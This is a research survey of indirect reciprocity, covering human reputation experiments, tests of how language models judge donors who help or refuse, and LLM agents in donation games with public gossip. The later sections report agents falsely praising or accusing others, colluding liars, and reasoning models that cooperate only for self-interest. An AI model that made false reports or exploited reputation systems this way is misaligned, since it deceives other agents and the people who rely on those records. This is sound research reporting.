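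### Whether people excuse a justified refusal

The strongest evidence that people don't excuse donors who refuse to help defectors comes from a game that Milinski and colleagues ran in 2001. Each of 23 groups had six ordinary participants and a seventh player whom the experimenters had secretly told to refuse every request. Under a standing rule, donors who refused this player should have kept their reputations. Milinski reports that other participants refused to help these donors almost as often as Image Scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. The donors seem to have expected this, because they made up for refusing the planted player by refusing others less often, which would have been pointless if they had expected to be excused.

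Swakman and colleagues found the opposite when donors had looked up the context. In their regression, the odds that C helped A after A had refused B were about 16 times as high if B had refused in all three displayed choices as if B had helped in all three. Tateishi and Imada report that Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) also found that donors who refused bad recipients later received help more often than donors who refused good ones. Cooperation in that experiment was highest when participants could see context. However, Milinski cites the same experiment as agreeing with his own.

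The experiments conflict partly because they compare different things. A justified refusal can harm a donor's reputation less than an unjustified one and still harm it more than helping would. Vignette studies can test both comparisons because participants rate each case on a scale. Yamamoto and colleagues ran three vignette studies in 2020, each with 200 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. In the first, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift, and the colleague agrees or refuses. The worker who asks is either always willing to cover for others or often takes time off for selfish reasons. The second study was about a neighbour asking for personal advice, and the third was about a giving game.

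Participants rated the donor on three five-point questions, such as how reliable the donor seemed, so total scores could range from 3 to 15, with a midpoint of 9. The table gives the median scores implied by the paper's regressions.

| Scenario | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 13 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
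| Personal advice | 13 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Giving game | 11 | 8 | 11 | 9 |

The median rating for a justified refusal was exactly at the midpoint in all three studies. The ratings had a single peak there, so most participants apparently neither approved nor disapproved, rather than splitting into those who excuse such refusals and those who condemn them.

A neutral rating could mean that the donor's reputation falls to neutral or that it stays where it was. These vignettes could not distinguish the two because the donors had no earlier reputation. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025) therefore also varied the donor's reputation in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*. They collected 1,850 responses to 18 versions of the story, in which donor and recipient each had a good, bad or unknown reputation. Helping raised the donor's reputation by one level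 and refusing lowered it by one level, up to the ends of the scale. The exception was refusing a bad recipient, which left the donor's reputation unchanged.

On this evidence, people neither reward nor punish justified refusals, which meets the theoretical requirement that a good donor stay good after refusing to help a bad recipient. The rule people use resembles Standing (L1), the norm that did best in Murase and Hilbe's contest under private assessment, except that reputations change one step at a time.

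### Whether people condemn help for a defector

Almost no evidence suggests that people judge as harshly as Stern Judging prescribes. In the 2020 vignettes, donors who helped a bad recipient scored 11 or 12, well above the midpoint and at most one point below donors who helped a good one. *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation* (Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result from a game. According to Tateishi and Imada's summary, participants who knew that someone had helped went on to help that person, regardless of who had received the help.

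Other studies found a mild preference for donors who help the deserving. In Swakman and colleagues' game, the odds that C helped A were about 2.8 times as high if A had helped somebody with a perfect record as if A had helped somebody who always refused. That effect is much smaller than the one for refusals, and when the researchers analysed participants individually, only one responded significantly to whom A had helped. Mashima and Takahashi's vignette study, also summarised by Tateishi and Imada, may explain why the effect is weak. Participants considered helping a bad recipient more generous than helping a good one, but less socially appropriate, and they were less willing to cooperate afterwards with a donor who had done it.

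Tateishi and Imada tested whether people judge more strictly within their own group. They divided 604 Japanese participants into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and asked them to rate donors from 0 to 100 in 16 situations. Donors who helped a good recipient scored about 4 points higher than donors who helped a bad one. Donors who refused a good recipient scored about 16 points lower than donors who refused a bad one.

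Group membership affected only the smaller of these gaps. When donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group, the recipient's reputation changed the rating of a donor who helped by about 6 points more than when both belonged to the other group. Membership made no clear difference to the gap for donors who refused. People may therefore object to helping defectors mainly within their own community, but a difference of 6 points on a 100-point scale suggests only mild disapproval.

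In Tateishi and Imada's study, participants said they would be more willing to give to a donor who had refused a good recipient than to one who had refused a bad recipient, even though they had rated the first donor lower. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation for this. No money depended on the participants' answers. In Swakman and colleagues' game, where money was at stake, participants favoured the donor with the better excuse for refusing.

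### Why people make so little use of context

Tateishi and Imada suggest that memory load could explain why their participants used context and those in the 2001 game did not, but they did not test this. Participants in the 2001 game had to follow six other players for 16 rounds while making their own choices. Tateishi and Imada's participants only judged other people's choices, and had to answer questions about each situation correctly before rating it. The 2001 game provides some evidence against the explanation, because the twelve groups that saw context on the screen treated justified refusals in much the same way as the eleven that did not.

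Milinski suspects that people may already have come to prefer a cruder rule than standing because it still works when the record has gaps. Such gaps can't directly explain the results of his game, where everyone had watched every interaction. People would need to have brought the preference with them as a habit, and the experiment can't test where such a habit came from.

If the difficulty lies in working out who deserves what, showing people a computed score should remove it. In a laboratory experiment for her thesis, Marietta Leina had the computer apply Leimar and Hammerstein's version of standing and show donors only the resulting score, 0 or 1. Other participants saw a conventional image score. Participants helped more overall under image scoring, especially when helping cost everyone the same. Under standing, help depended more on the recipient's score.

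The image score in that experiment was a count and the standing score was a yes or no, so the format could have caused some of the difference. Marietta Leina therefore ran a second experiment with a two-level image score and Sugden's stricter version of standing. Sugden's rule sustained reciprocal help most effectively. People can evidently act on a contextual reputation if something else computes it, as a registry could do for agents, but this doesn't show that they would reach the same verdicts themselves.

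The price of information also clearly matters, since lookups fell sharply in Swakman and colleagues' game when context cost 5 points. But price affects only whether people look, so it can't explain why participants in the vignette studies, who were given the context, still declined to call a justified refusal good.

Distrust of motives could explain that. A donor who refuses a defector also saves the cost of helping, so an observer can't tell whether the refusal was principled or selfish. In the 2025 vignettes, only donors who already had a good reputation were rated good after a justified refusal, which is consistent with this explanation. However, none of the studies varied the donor's motive directly. Distrust also may not be the whole explanation, because Milinski reports that people who pay to punish a defector gain no reputation from it either, even though they save nothing. Yamamoto,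 Okada and Suzuki infer that people are more generally reluctant to approve morally of punishment, even when the target deserves it.

Choices in games can also understate how much people care about context, because donors have to think about how others will judge them. The scores in Engelmann and Fischbacher's game did not show whom a player had refused, so players could not distinguish punishment from ordinary selfishness. Donors whose own scores were visible paid less attention to the recipient's score than donors whose scores were hidden. Some donors with visible scores probably helped low scorers in order to protect their own scores, which is the weakness the theory predicts for Image Scoring.

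### Whether human judgements deter defectors

In Ule and colleagues' game, participants who rewarded good reputations earned more than those who never helped only when donors could also reduce a recipient's earnings. Donors could help, do nothing, or pay 50 francs of experimental money to hurt the recipient. In six groups, hurting had no effect on the recipient's earnings, so refusing help was the only effective sanction, as in the donation game. Participants who never helped earned the most in these groups, about 24 francs a round, compared with 14 for those who rewarded a good image score and 11 for those who rewarded good standing. In the other eight groups, hurting took 250 francs from the recipient. Donors seldom hurt anyone, but when they did, they mainly hurt defectors, whose earnings fell to about 6 francs a round, while both kinds of rewarder earned about 14.

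Fourteen groups is a small sample, and some of these differences are only marginally significant. The benefit of help was also just 1.25 times its cost, which leaves little room for observers who ignore context or judge inconsistently. Engelmann and Fischbacher used a ratio of 2.5 and still found that players who tried only to protect their own scores, about 15% of the total, earned more than players who responded to others' scores.

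A mix of strategies may be normal. Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019), in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, showed that several strategies coexist in every cooperative equilibrium of their model. In their laboratory experiment, more than 75% of participants played one of the predicted strategies.

Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki also simulated a population in which everyone judged by the rule they had found, with a shared record, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. When 2% of attempts to help failed and random newcomers entered at a rate of 2%, most agents came to help everyone except those with a bad reputation, and cooperation approached 100%. With 5% failures and 1% newcomers, the population settled on helping only neutral recipients, and cooperation stayed at about a third. The simulation had no assessment errors, so it does not show how well the human rule would work when agents privately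 disagree about reputations.

### Agents with perfect recall

A software agent with a complete log doesn't forget who refused whom, and it can look up B's history with almost no effort. Results that depend on human limits, such as the fall in lookups at a price of 5 points, are therefore a poor guide to its behaviour. The vignettes are a better guide because participants had the relevant facts in front of them, so any hesitation came from their values rather than from forgetting.

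But the vignettes also remove disagreement about B, which recall can't resolve. Yamamoto and colleagues made the recipients in their giving game perfect cooperators or perfect defectors so that all participants would agree about them. In a real log, B might have refused six requests out of ten, some of them from other defectors, and two agents with the same log could still disagree about B. Swakman and colleagues' participants could look back only one step, at what A had seen of B's record, and could not check whether B's refusals were justified.

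The laboratory experiments used groups of 7 to 16 people who played at most 100 rounds. They can show that people respond to reputation under these conditions, but not whether a rule would survive among thousands of agents, including some that their operators designed to exploit it. The vignette ratings above came from Japanese adults recruited online, and Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki caution that the norm they found may partly reflect Japanese culture.

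In all of these studies, the donors were people or unnamed players in a game. People may withhold approval from a justified refusal because they suspect the donor refused to save money. If so, they might judge a software agent differently when it has no money of its own, or they might suspect its operator instead.

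## Tests of how language models judge helping and refusing

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave vignettes to 21 language models, from Llama 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They wanted to know how cooperation would change if people took their opinions of one another from such a model. This assumption may fit agents built on language models better than it fits people, because an agent will judge as its model does unless its operator programs in another rule.

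In each prompt, Pires and colleagues told the model that it had earlier thought well or badly of the recipient, and that the donor had now chosen to help or not. The model had to call the donor "good" or "bad". They combined five phrasings, nine contexts and every ordered pair of 16 names with the two actions and the two reputations, which made 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each combination of action and reputation. One context gave no reason for the two people meeting. In another, the recipient needed money to eat, and they told the model that helping would benefit the recipient more than it cost the donor.

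The share of "good" answers in each cell gives four probabilities that describe the model's assessment rule. In the column order of the table below, Stern Judging is (1,0,0,1). The paper's methods text misprints it as (1,0,0,0), which is Shunning.

Pires and colleagues set every model to give its most likely answer instead of sampling from several. A probability of 53% therefore means that the model approved of the donor in 53% of the stories, not that its answer would change about half the time on the same story.

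### Agreement about good recipients, disagreement about bad ones

The table shows the share of "good" verdicts for 11 of the models. The last column shows the result of the stability test for a shared record, calculated from these shares with a 2% assessment error rate.

| Model | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient | *b*/*c* at which discriminators are stable |
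|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% | 1.04 to 1.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% | 1.05 to 1.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 3% | 100% | 31% | 1.08 to 1.51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 15% | 100% | 62% | 1.22 to 2.78 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% | 1.30 to 3.34 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 3% | 84% | 68% | 1.07 to 6.76 |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% | 1.04 to 4.80 |
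| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 3% | 62% | 70% | Above 1.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% | Above 1.07 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% | 1.08 to 2.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% | Never |

Apart from Llama 2 7B, which approved of almost everyone, the models judged conduct towards good recipients much as all four standard rules prescribe. They disagreed about bad recipients. Fifteen of the 21 approved of helping a bad recipient in more than 95% of stories, but they varied widely in how often they excused a refusal. Most therefore fell between Image Scoring and Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed Image Scoring with Shunning, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule for bad recipients.

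In most model families, the newer or larger model was closer to Simple Standing. For example, DeepSeek V3 excused 30% of refusals to help a bad recipient, while DeepSeek R1, which has the same number of parameters, excused 68%. However, the Llama and Gemma families did not follow this pattern, and most families had only two models in the test.

The models' verdicts resemble those of the people in Yamamoto and colleagues' vignettes, who rated donors almost as highly for helping a bad recipient as for helping a good one. Those participants gave justified refusals a neutral score, but the models were told not to give neutral answers. A model that called half of the donors who made such refusals good might have called them neutral if it had been allowed to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often gave no verdict, mostly when the donor had refused or the prompt did not state the costs. Pires and colleagues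 left these answers out of the averages, so the figures for both models cover only the stories they judged.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, discriminators are stable under the verdicts of only six of the 21 models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Grok 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 2 7B fails because it hardly penalises refusing a good recipient. The other 14 reward help for bad recipients too much.

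### Cooperation when everyone shares the model's verdicts

Pires and colleagues also simulated what would happen if everyone in a population judged others by one model's rule. Their population has 100 agents, each of which always helps, never helps or acts as a discriminator. Agents usually copy others who earn more, and about 1% of the time they switch to a random strategy. With *b*/*c* = 5 and 1% errors in both acting and judging, the researchers calculated how often agents help in the long run, which they call the cooperation index.

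| Rule the population uses | Cooperation index, shared record |
|---|---|
| Stern Judging | About 0.96 |
| Simple Standing | About 0.75 |
| Image Scoring | About 0.51 |
| Shunning | About 0.24 |

Most of the models fall along the edge between Image Scoring and Simple Standing, where the index is between 0.5 and 0.75. Only Llama 3.3 70B's rule reached the highest levels.

Simple Standing scores lower than Stern Judging because it penalises unconditional helpers less. If *c* = 1 and nearly everyone is a discriminator, the paper's equations imply that, for each pair of turns as donor and recipient, an unconditional helper earns about 0.02 less than a discriminator under Simple Standing and about 0.11 less under Stern Judging. A gap of 0.02 barely affects whom agents copy, so unconditional helpers can become common by chance, which allows defectors to spread.

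Image Scoring's index of 0.51 is compatible with the proof that the rule is unstable. The proof concerns whether a population of discriminators can keep out rare deviants, while the index is an average over a population that need not settle. Under Image Scoring with these parameters, all three strategies earn the same when about 21% of agents are discriminators. Above that share, unconditional helpers earn the most and spread, which reduces the share of discriminators. Below it, defectors earn the most.

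Cooperation can recover under Image Scoring because nearly all defectors have bad reputations. A few discriminators among them refuse almost everyone, lose almost nothing, and can increase by chance until they exceed 21% again. This recovery depends on random switching and imperfect copying. In the model, an agent that compares itself with another earning one point more copies it only 73% of the time. The index covers only three strategies, so it doesn't measure how a model's rule would perform against an agent designed to exploit that rule, such as one that refuses just often enough to keep a good reputation.

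Small departures from the standard rules can greatly change the level of cooperation. GPT-4o looks close to Simple Standing when it judges conduct towards bad recipients, but its rule produced little cooperation because it also approved of a fifth of refusals to help good recipients. Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged conduct towards bad recipients fairly similarly to each other, but they produced very different levels of cooperation because Gemini approved of 25% of refusals to help good recipients and Phi-4 only 3%. Grok 2 had no clear rule for bad recipients, but it condemned every refusal to help a good one and sustained high cooperation.

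### Cooperation when opinions are private

The ranking reversed when agents kept private opinions. Under Llama 3.3 70B's rule, cooperation fell to nearly zero, as theory predicts for a rule close to Stern Judging. The rules closest to Image Scoring, such as those of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-3.5 Mini, held up best. Because they largely ignore the recipient's reputation, they produced about the same moderate level of cooperation with private opinions as with a shared record.

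Rules that excuse refusals also make it harder for cooperation to recover after a collapse, because defectors can regain good reputations by refusing to help one another. Under both Simple Standing and Stern Judging, a discriminator that arrives in a population of defectors wastes help on about half of the agents it meets.

The private case in this model is especially difficult because the equations treat two observers' opinions of agents with the same strategy as independent. This is close to the condition under which Murase and Hilbe proved that no cooperative norm is stable. Software agents that consult the same language model about the same log would agree much more closely than the equations assume.

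Agents built on different models could disagree even if they have the same information and agree that a recipient is bad. Llama 3.3 70B approved of 83% of refusals to help a bad recipient, while Claude 3.5 Haiku approved of 14%. If both judged the same stories, they would disagree on at least 69% of these refusals, and also on at least 69% of the cases where a bad recipient was helped. Pires and colleagues simulated only populations in which every agent uses the same model and left mixed populations to future work, but an open network would probably contain many models.

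### Changing the verdicts with instructions

An operator can try to change a model's assessment rule by adding a sentence to the prompt. Pires and colleagues report results for four such sentences on four models. The table shows how often each model approved of refusing to help a bad recipient.

| Added instruction | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 53% | 1% | 21% |
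| The verdict may affect whether others help, and the goal is to maximize cooperation | 44% | 48% | 0% | 15% |
| Consider whether the verdict clearly rewards cooperation and discourages its absence | 30% | 37% | 0% | 15% |
| Consider what you would have done as the donor | 68% | 84% | 0% | 14% |
| Consider what would happen if everyone judged this way | 43% | 47% | 0% | 15% |

When told to maximize cooperation, all four models moved towards Image Scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro approved of helping recipients with bad reputations in 87% of stories, up from 62%, and excused fewer refusals. The models apparently treated the goal as a reason to praise every act of help and condemn every refusal. This approach makes sense for a single act, but it ignores how reputations influence later choices.

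By moving verdicts towards Image Scoring, the instruction protects cooperation when agents' opinions are private, but it can undermine cooperation when agents share a record. Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts make discriminators stable at any *b*/*c* above about 1.07 without the instruction, but only between 1.12 and 2.45 with it, so discriminators would no longer be stable at *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.

The instruction to reward cooperation clearly also made the models less willing to excuse refusals. The other two instructions had less predictable effects. Asking Phi-4 to consider what it would have done as the donor moved it towards Simple Standing. The same instruction made Llama 3.1 8B harsher, and its approval of helping a good recipient fell from 85% of stories to 43%. When Llama was asked to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did, this share fell to 2%, and it condemned nearly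 every donor whatever the donor had done. An operator who adds a well-meant instruction without testing all four cells could therefore disable the reputation system.

None of these instructions described the rule the model should use. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* tested more explicit guidance on newer models. Between September and December 2025, the researchers asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge a player's choice in a three-player game, where each player could contribute to a common pool. The prompt gave all three players' reputations and called the two choices X and Y, so that words such as "cooperate" would not influence the verdict. Each model judged each combination of action and reputations 50 times.

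With only this information, both models judged much as Image Scoring does. The researchers then tried adding two kinds of background to the prompt. One summarised what the leading eight have in common, including that a good player may refuse to help a bad one. The other explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and that refusing could sometimes be an acceptable sanction. With either background, the models approved less often of contributing alongside bad players and more often of refusing to do so.

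The change was greatest when both of the other players were bad. According to the paper's analysis, however, stability depends on the case where only one of them is bad, because groups with two bad players are rare when cooperation is working. When only one was bad, the models excused a good player's refusal only occasionally, perhaps because withholding a contribution also hurts the other good player. A refusal in the donation game affects only the bad recipient, so the models might have excused more refusals there.

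The wording may also have favoured contributors, because the prompt used neutral labels but described contributing as voluntarily taking on a personal burden for a shared outcome. The game, the question and the amount of information all differ from those in Pires and colleagues' study, so these results don't show that newer models are moving back from Simple Standing to Image Scoring.

### The effect of names and context

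In Pires and colleagues' study, changing the apparent gender or region of the people in a story shifted the average verdict by at most almost 10 percentage points, mostly when the donor refused. The models were more likely to approve of a woman refusing a man than of a man refusing a woman. Region had a larger effect when the two names came from different regions.

The context mattered more. The models were almost 40% less likely to excuse a refusal to help a recipient with a bad reputation when the prompt named a concrete need and stated the costs and benefits than when it described a vague request. Even a model that usually excuses such refusals apparently judges that such a recipient still has a claim on others if they need money to eat. This may be good moral judgement, but it makes the rule harder for other agents to predict. An exploiter could also phrase its requests so that refusing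 them looks bad.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small gave consistent verdicts across names and contexts, while Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B were highly sensitive to them. So the only model near Stern Judging was also among the least consistent. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also rated the wrongness of an act differently depending on the role of the user who asked.

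In an agent network, the names could be account names, developers or countries of origin. Removing them before asking an observer for a verdict would prevent these biases with little downside. Removing the context is riskier, because the observer may need it to recognise that a refusal was justified.

### Newer models and judgements of AI agents

Pires and colleagues tested only models from early 2025 or before, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested six later models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, on a related question in *Beyond Right and Wrong*. They described 450 violations of everyday norms to the models, asked how observers would and should respond, and compared the answers with those of 871 people.

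The models predicted more punishment than people did. Participants thought strangers would take no action about 60% of the time, whereas the models too often predicted gossip or a verbal confrontation. When asked what observers should do, the models chose gossip less often and confrontation more often, while people still preferred restraint. Observers who expect more punishment might be quicker to condemn defectors. But the study covered only responses to the original offence, so it doesn't show how these models would judge somebody who punished the offender by refusing to help.

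All of these vignettes describe people, and models may judge AI agents differently, partly because they may already have opinions about particular models. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Qwen3.6 favoured American models when tested in English, while Gemma showed no preference beyond the noise. Its author began the test after noticing that Claude Opus 5 expected bugs in code that OpenAI's Codex had not yet written. If observers start with such opinions, two agents with identical records could have different reputations.

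An agent's own record may outweigh its group label. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), OpenAI and Claude models shared points for ten rounds in small societies with arbitrary group labels. Agents favoured their own group after seeing its members favour one another, but the stronger models followed an individual's record when it conflicted with the group's. When a member betrayed the others, these models gave less to that member but did not punish the rest of its group.

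In mid-2024, Bo, Mok and Anderson asked eight language models to rate how much they trusted a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks (*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, 2026). All eight gave the human expert higher ratings on average, and they trusted the algorithm even less when the prompt called it an "LLM agent". The models then saw ten predictions from each and had to bet on one. They disproportionately chose the algorithm, even when the human had been right more often.

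Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5. The average difference in trust almost disappeared, the models rated the algorithm higher more often than before, and they were better at betting on whichever predictor had been more accurate. Models' attitudes towards AI changed considerably in about 18 months, so a model's assessment rule would also need retesting after each upgrade.

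The contrast between ratings and bets also means that how a model rates a donor may not predict how an agent built on it will treat that donor. Better information doesn't necessarily make agents more cooperative. In *CoopEval* (2026), model agents cooperated slightly less when given the higher-order information about a co-player's past that they would need to recognise a justified refusal.

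## Experiments with language model agents that rely on reputation

When Pires and colleagues asked language models to judge donors, the answers had no effect on the models' own payoffs. Other researchers have built agents that play for points and decide for themselves how much a partner's record matters. Their experiments test whether reputation makes the agents cooperate, and how easily a defector or a liar can exploit them.

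### Strategies that evolved over ten generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a donation game in which donors choose how much to give. Every agent in a group ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Each agent started with 10 units, wrote itself a one-sentence strategy and played 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. Recipients received double what donors gave. The six agents with the most units then moved on to the next generation, joined by six new agents that wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

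The models ended with very different holdings, and only Claude's groups tended to become more cooperative over the generations. In a shorter version that Vallinder and Hughes (2025) published under the same title, the charts of average final holdings run up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. The models differed less in generosity than in holdings, because gifts double in value and recipients pass them on. If every agent always gave 20% of its holdings, the final average would be about 37 units, compared with about 390 at 50% and about 5,400 at 80%.

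Claude's groups also failed to develop cooperation in two of the five runs. First-generation agents gave an average of 44% and 47% in those runs, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs a minimum level of initial generosity to avoid mutual defection. Five runs are too few to establish such a threshold, but the pattern fits the theory, in which cooperation and universal defection can both be stable.

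Before giving, a donor saw what share the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what share the recipient's partner in that turn had given in the turn before, and the same information one step further back. Vallinder and Hughes chose this as the least information agents would need to excuse justified refusals. If recipient A had given nothing to B, the donor could check whether B had been stingy too.

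The published evolved strategies don't use the chain this way. One tenth-generation Claude agent gave a weighted average of the three shares, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own, plus 19 percentage points, up to 89%. If the recipient had given less than 24%, the agent used a harsher formula, with a minimum of 25%. The table shows the share A would receive from this agent if the third agent in the chain had given half. It leaves out the strategy's small random and periodic adjustments.

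| A's last choice as donor | B had given 80% | B had given nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A gave B 80% | 89% | 82% |
| A gave B nothing | 25% | 25% |

A gets no credit for refusing a stingy partner, so the strategy is close to Image Scoring. A GPT-4o agent used a cruder strategy, giving 7 points more if anyone in the chain had given over 50% and 4 points less if anyone had given under 25%, so B's stinginess counted against A however A had responded. None of the other printed strategies excuses a justified refusal either.

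Still, when Vallinder and Hughes shortened the chain to the recipient's own last gift, cooperation increased less among Claude agents and did not emerge among Gemini agents. They note that the longer chain may have helped only by showing agents how generous the rest of the group was.

In another variant, donors could give up units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in about 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents ended up richer on average, although they did it in only 0.06% of encounters (about four times in 7,200, if the figure covers all five runs). The threat of punishment alone may have made them richer, but Claude's runs varied so much that the improvement could also be partly luck.

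### Cooperation through public gossip

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of reputation more cleanly. In its main experiment, nine agents play the donation game with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, and no pair meets twice. The prompt describes each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, with its own long-run payoff as its only goal. After each encounter, the recipient posts a message about the donor to a public log in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Donors read the log before they choose.

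The researchers first worked out when such agents should cooperate. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to help in it, so nobody has a reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the start. Cooperation also fails in a game with no known end if there are no public messages, because the only witness to a donor's choice never meets that donor again.

With public messages, cooperation is possible if the discount factor γ, the weight an agent gives to a payoff one round later, is at least *c*/*b*. Donors and recipients swap roles each round, so a donor that helps loses *c* now and can expect *b* in the next round, which is worth γ*b* now. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, γ must be at least 0.2. Universal defection is also an equilibrium.

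The strategy in the proof shares Image Scoring's weakness of punishing donors who refuse to help defectors. Donors help anyone who has never been reported for defecting and refuse everyone else. Recipients truthfully report every refusal as a defection, even if the recipient is a known defector. If a donor with a clean record meets a defector, and all the other agents have clean records, the donor saves *c* by refusing but loses all future help. It therefore does better by helping the defector whenever γ*b* is greater than *c*.

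The proof does not cover this case. No agent gains by defecting first if the others would refuse to cooperate with defectors, but the others have no incentive to refuse unless observers excuse the refusal.

The table shows how often donors helped in the experiment. The discount factor was 0.99 except in the last column. According to the theory, self-interested agents can sustain cooperation only under the conditions in the second column of results.

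| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, discount factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
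| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |

The last four, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, never helped without gossip but helped between 69% and 100% of the time with it. An earlier study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), found that reasoning models become free-riders when agents contribute to a shared pool. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that such models help only when they benefit from helping, and that reputation can provide that benefit.

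DeepSeek-V3.1 gives the cleanest comparison because the same model was run with and without thinking. Both versions cooperated when agents could gossip and defected when they could not. They differed mainly when future payoffs counted for little. At a discount factor of 0.1, the version without thinking still helped 27% of the time, while the version with thinking never did. Kimi-K2-Instruct helped 52% of the time in that condition, so the results do not sharply separate reasoning models from chat models.

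Gossip also helped in a simulated market where sellers could save money by supplying low-quality goods and buyers posted reviews. With DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode, sellers chose high quality 11% of the time without reviews and 99% with them. GPT-4o mini sellers rose only from 0% to 13%, and total earnings barely changed.

### Refusing a known defector

Zhu and colleagues report that most models praised help, and that reasoning models mostly criticised defection in the donation game while chat models mostly described it neutrally. But they did not measure how agents judged a donor that refused a known defector separately from one that refused a recipient with a good record, so the results cannot show which assessment rule the agents used.

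The design also makes a justified refusal hard to recognise. The recipient is the only witness, so when a donor refuses to help a defector, the defector writes the public report and has no reason to mention its own record. A later reader would have to find earlier messages about the defector to work out that the refusal was fair. Models don't reliably excuse justified refusals even when the prompt states everyone's reputation, as the default verdicts of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* showed.

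### Three ways to exploit the agents

Defectors can take help without giving any, and liars can corrupt the record others rely on. Agents can also lose out by habitually helping when they will get nothing in return. Resisting one of these problems does not guarantee resisting the others.

#### Defectors

Zhu and colleagues added a "greedy" agent that always defected and never posted messages. The other agents mostly criticised it, and helped it less as they encountered it more often.

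In a game this short, a defector can do well before its reputation leads others to refuse it help. Each agent is a donor four times and a recipient four times. If the other eight always help one another and help the defector three times out of four, it ends with 15 points while the others average about 13.6. If they help it only twice, it ends with 10 and they average about 13.8. So at least two of its four donors have to refuse for the defector to score below the others' average.

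The test was also easy for the donors that refused the greedy agent. Because that agent was silent, nobody else learned of the refusals, so they could not harm the donors' reputations. This has the same effect as Staying, the rule under which a donor's reputation does not change when the recipient is bad. A defector that truthfully reported every refusal, which it could do at no loss to itself, would be a harder test because observers would have to decide whether to excuse the donor.

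#### False reporters

In a second attack, two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents comparing the public reports with each other and with their own experience.

This attack doesn't test justified refusals either. If the colluders criticise every regular donor they meet, a donor gets the same bad report whether it helps them or not, so it might as well refuse and save *c*. The colluders were also easy to identify because they never helped anyone. The experiment did not include liars that cooperated often enough to seem credible.

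Some false reports appeared without any attacker. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just defected. A Qwen3 agent received help from a donor, then accused the donor of defecting and advised others to refuse it. In the proof, a recipient's own payoff doesn't depend on what it reports, so it gains nothing by lying or by being accurate.

Zhu and colleagues also let donors post reports about their own behaviour, alongside the recipient's report. In a separate test, they replaced the recipient's words with a single digit (0 or 1), with or without an agreed meaning. The table shows how often donors helped under each arrangement.

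| Model | Words | Words, plus donor's own report | Digit, agreed meaning | Digit, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 94% | 73% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 47% | 26% |
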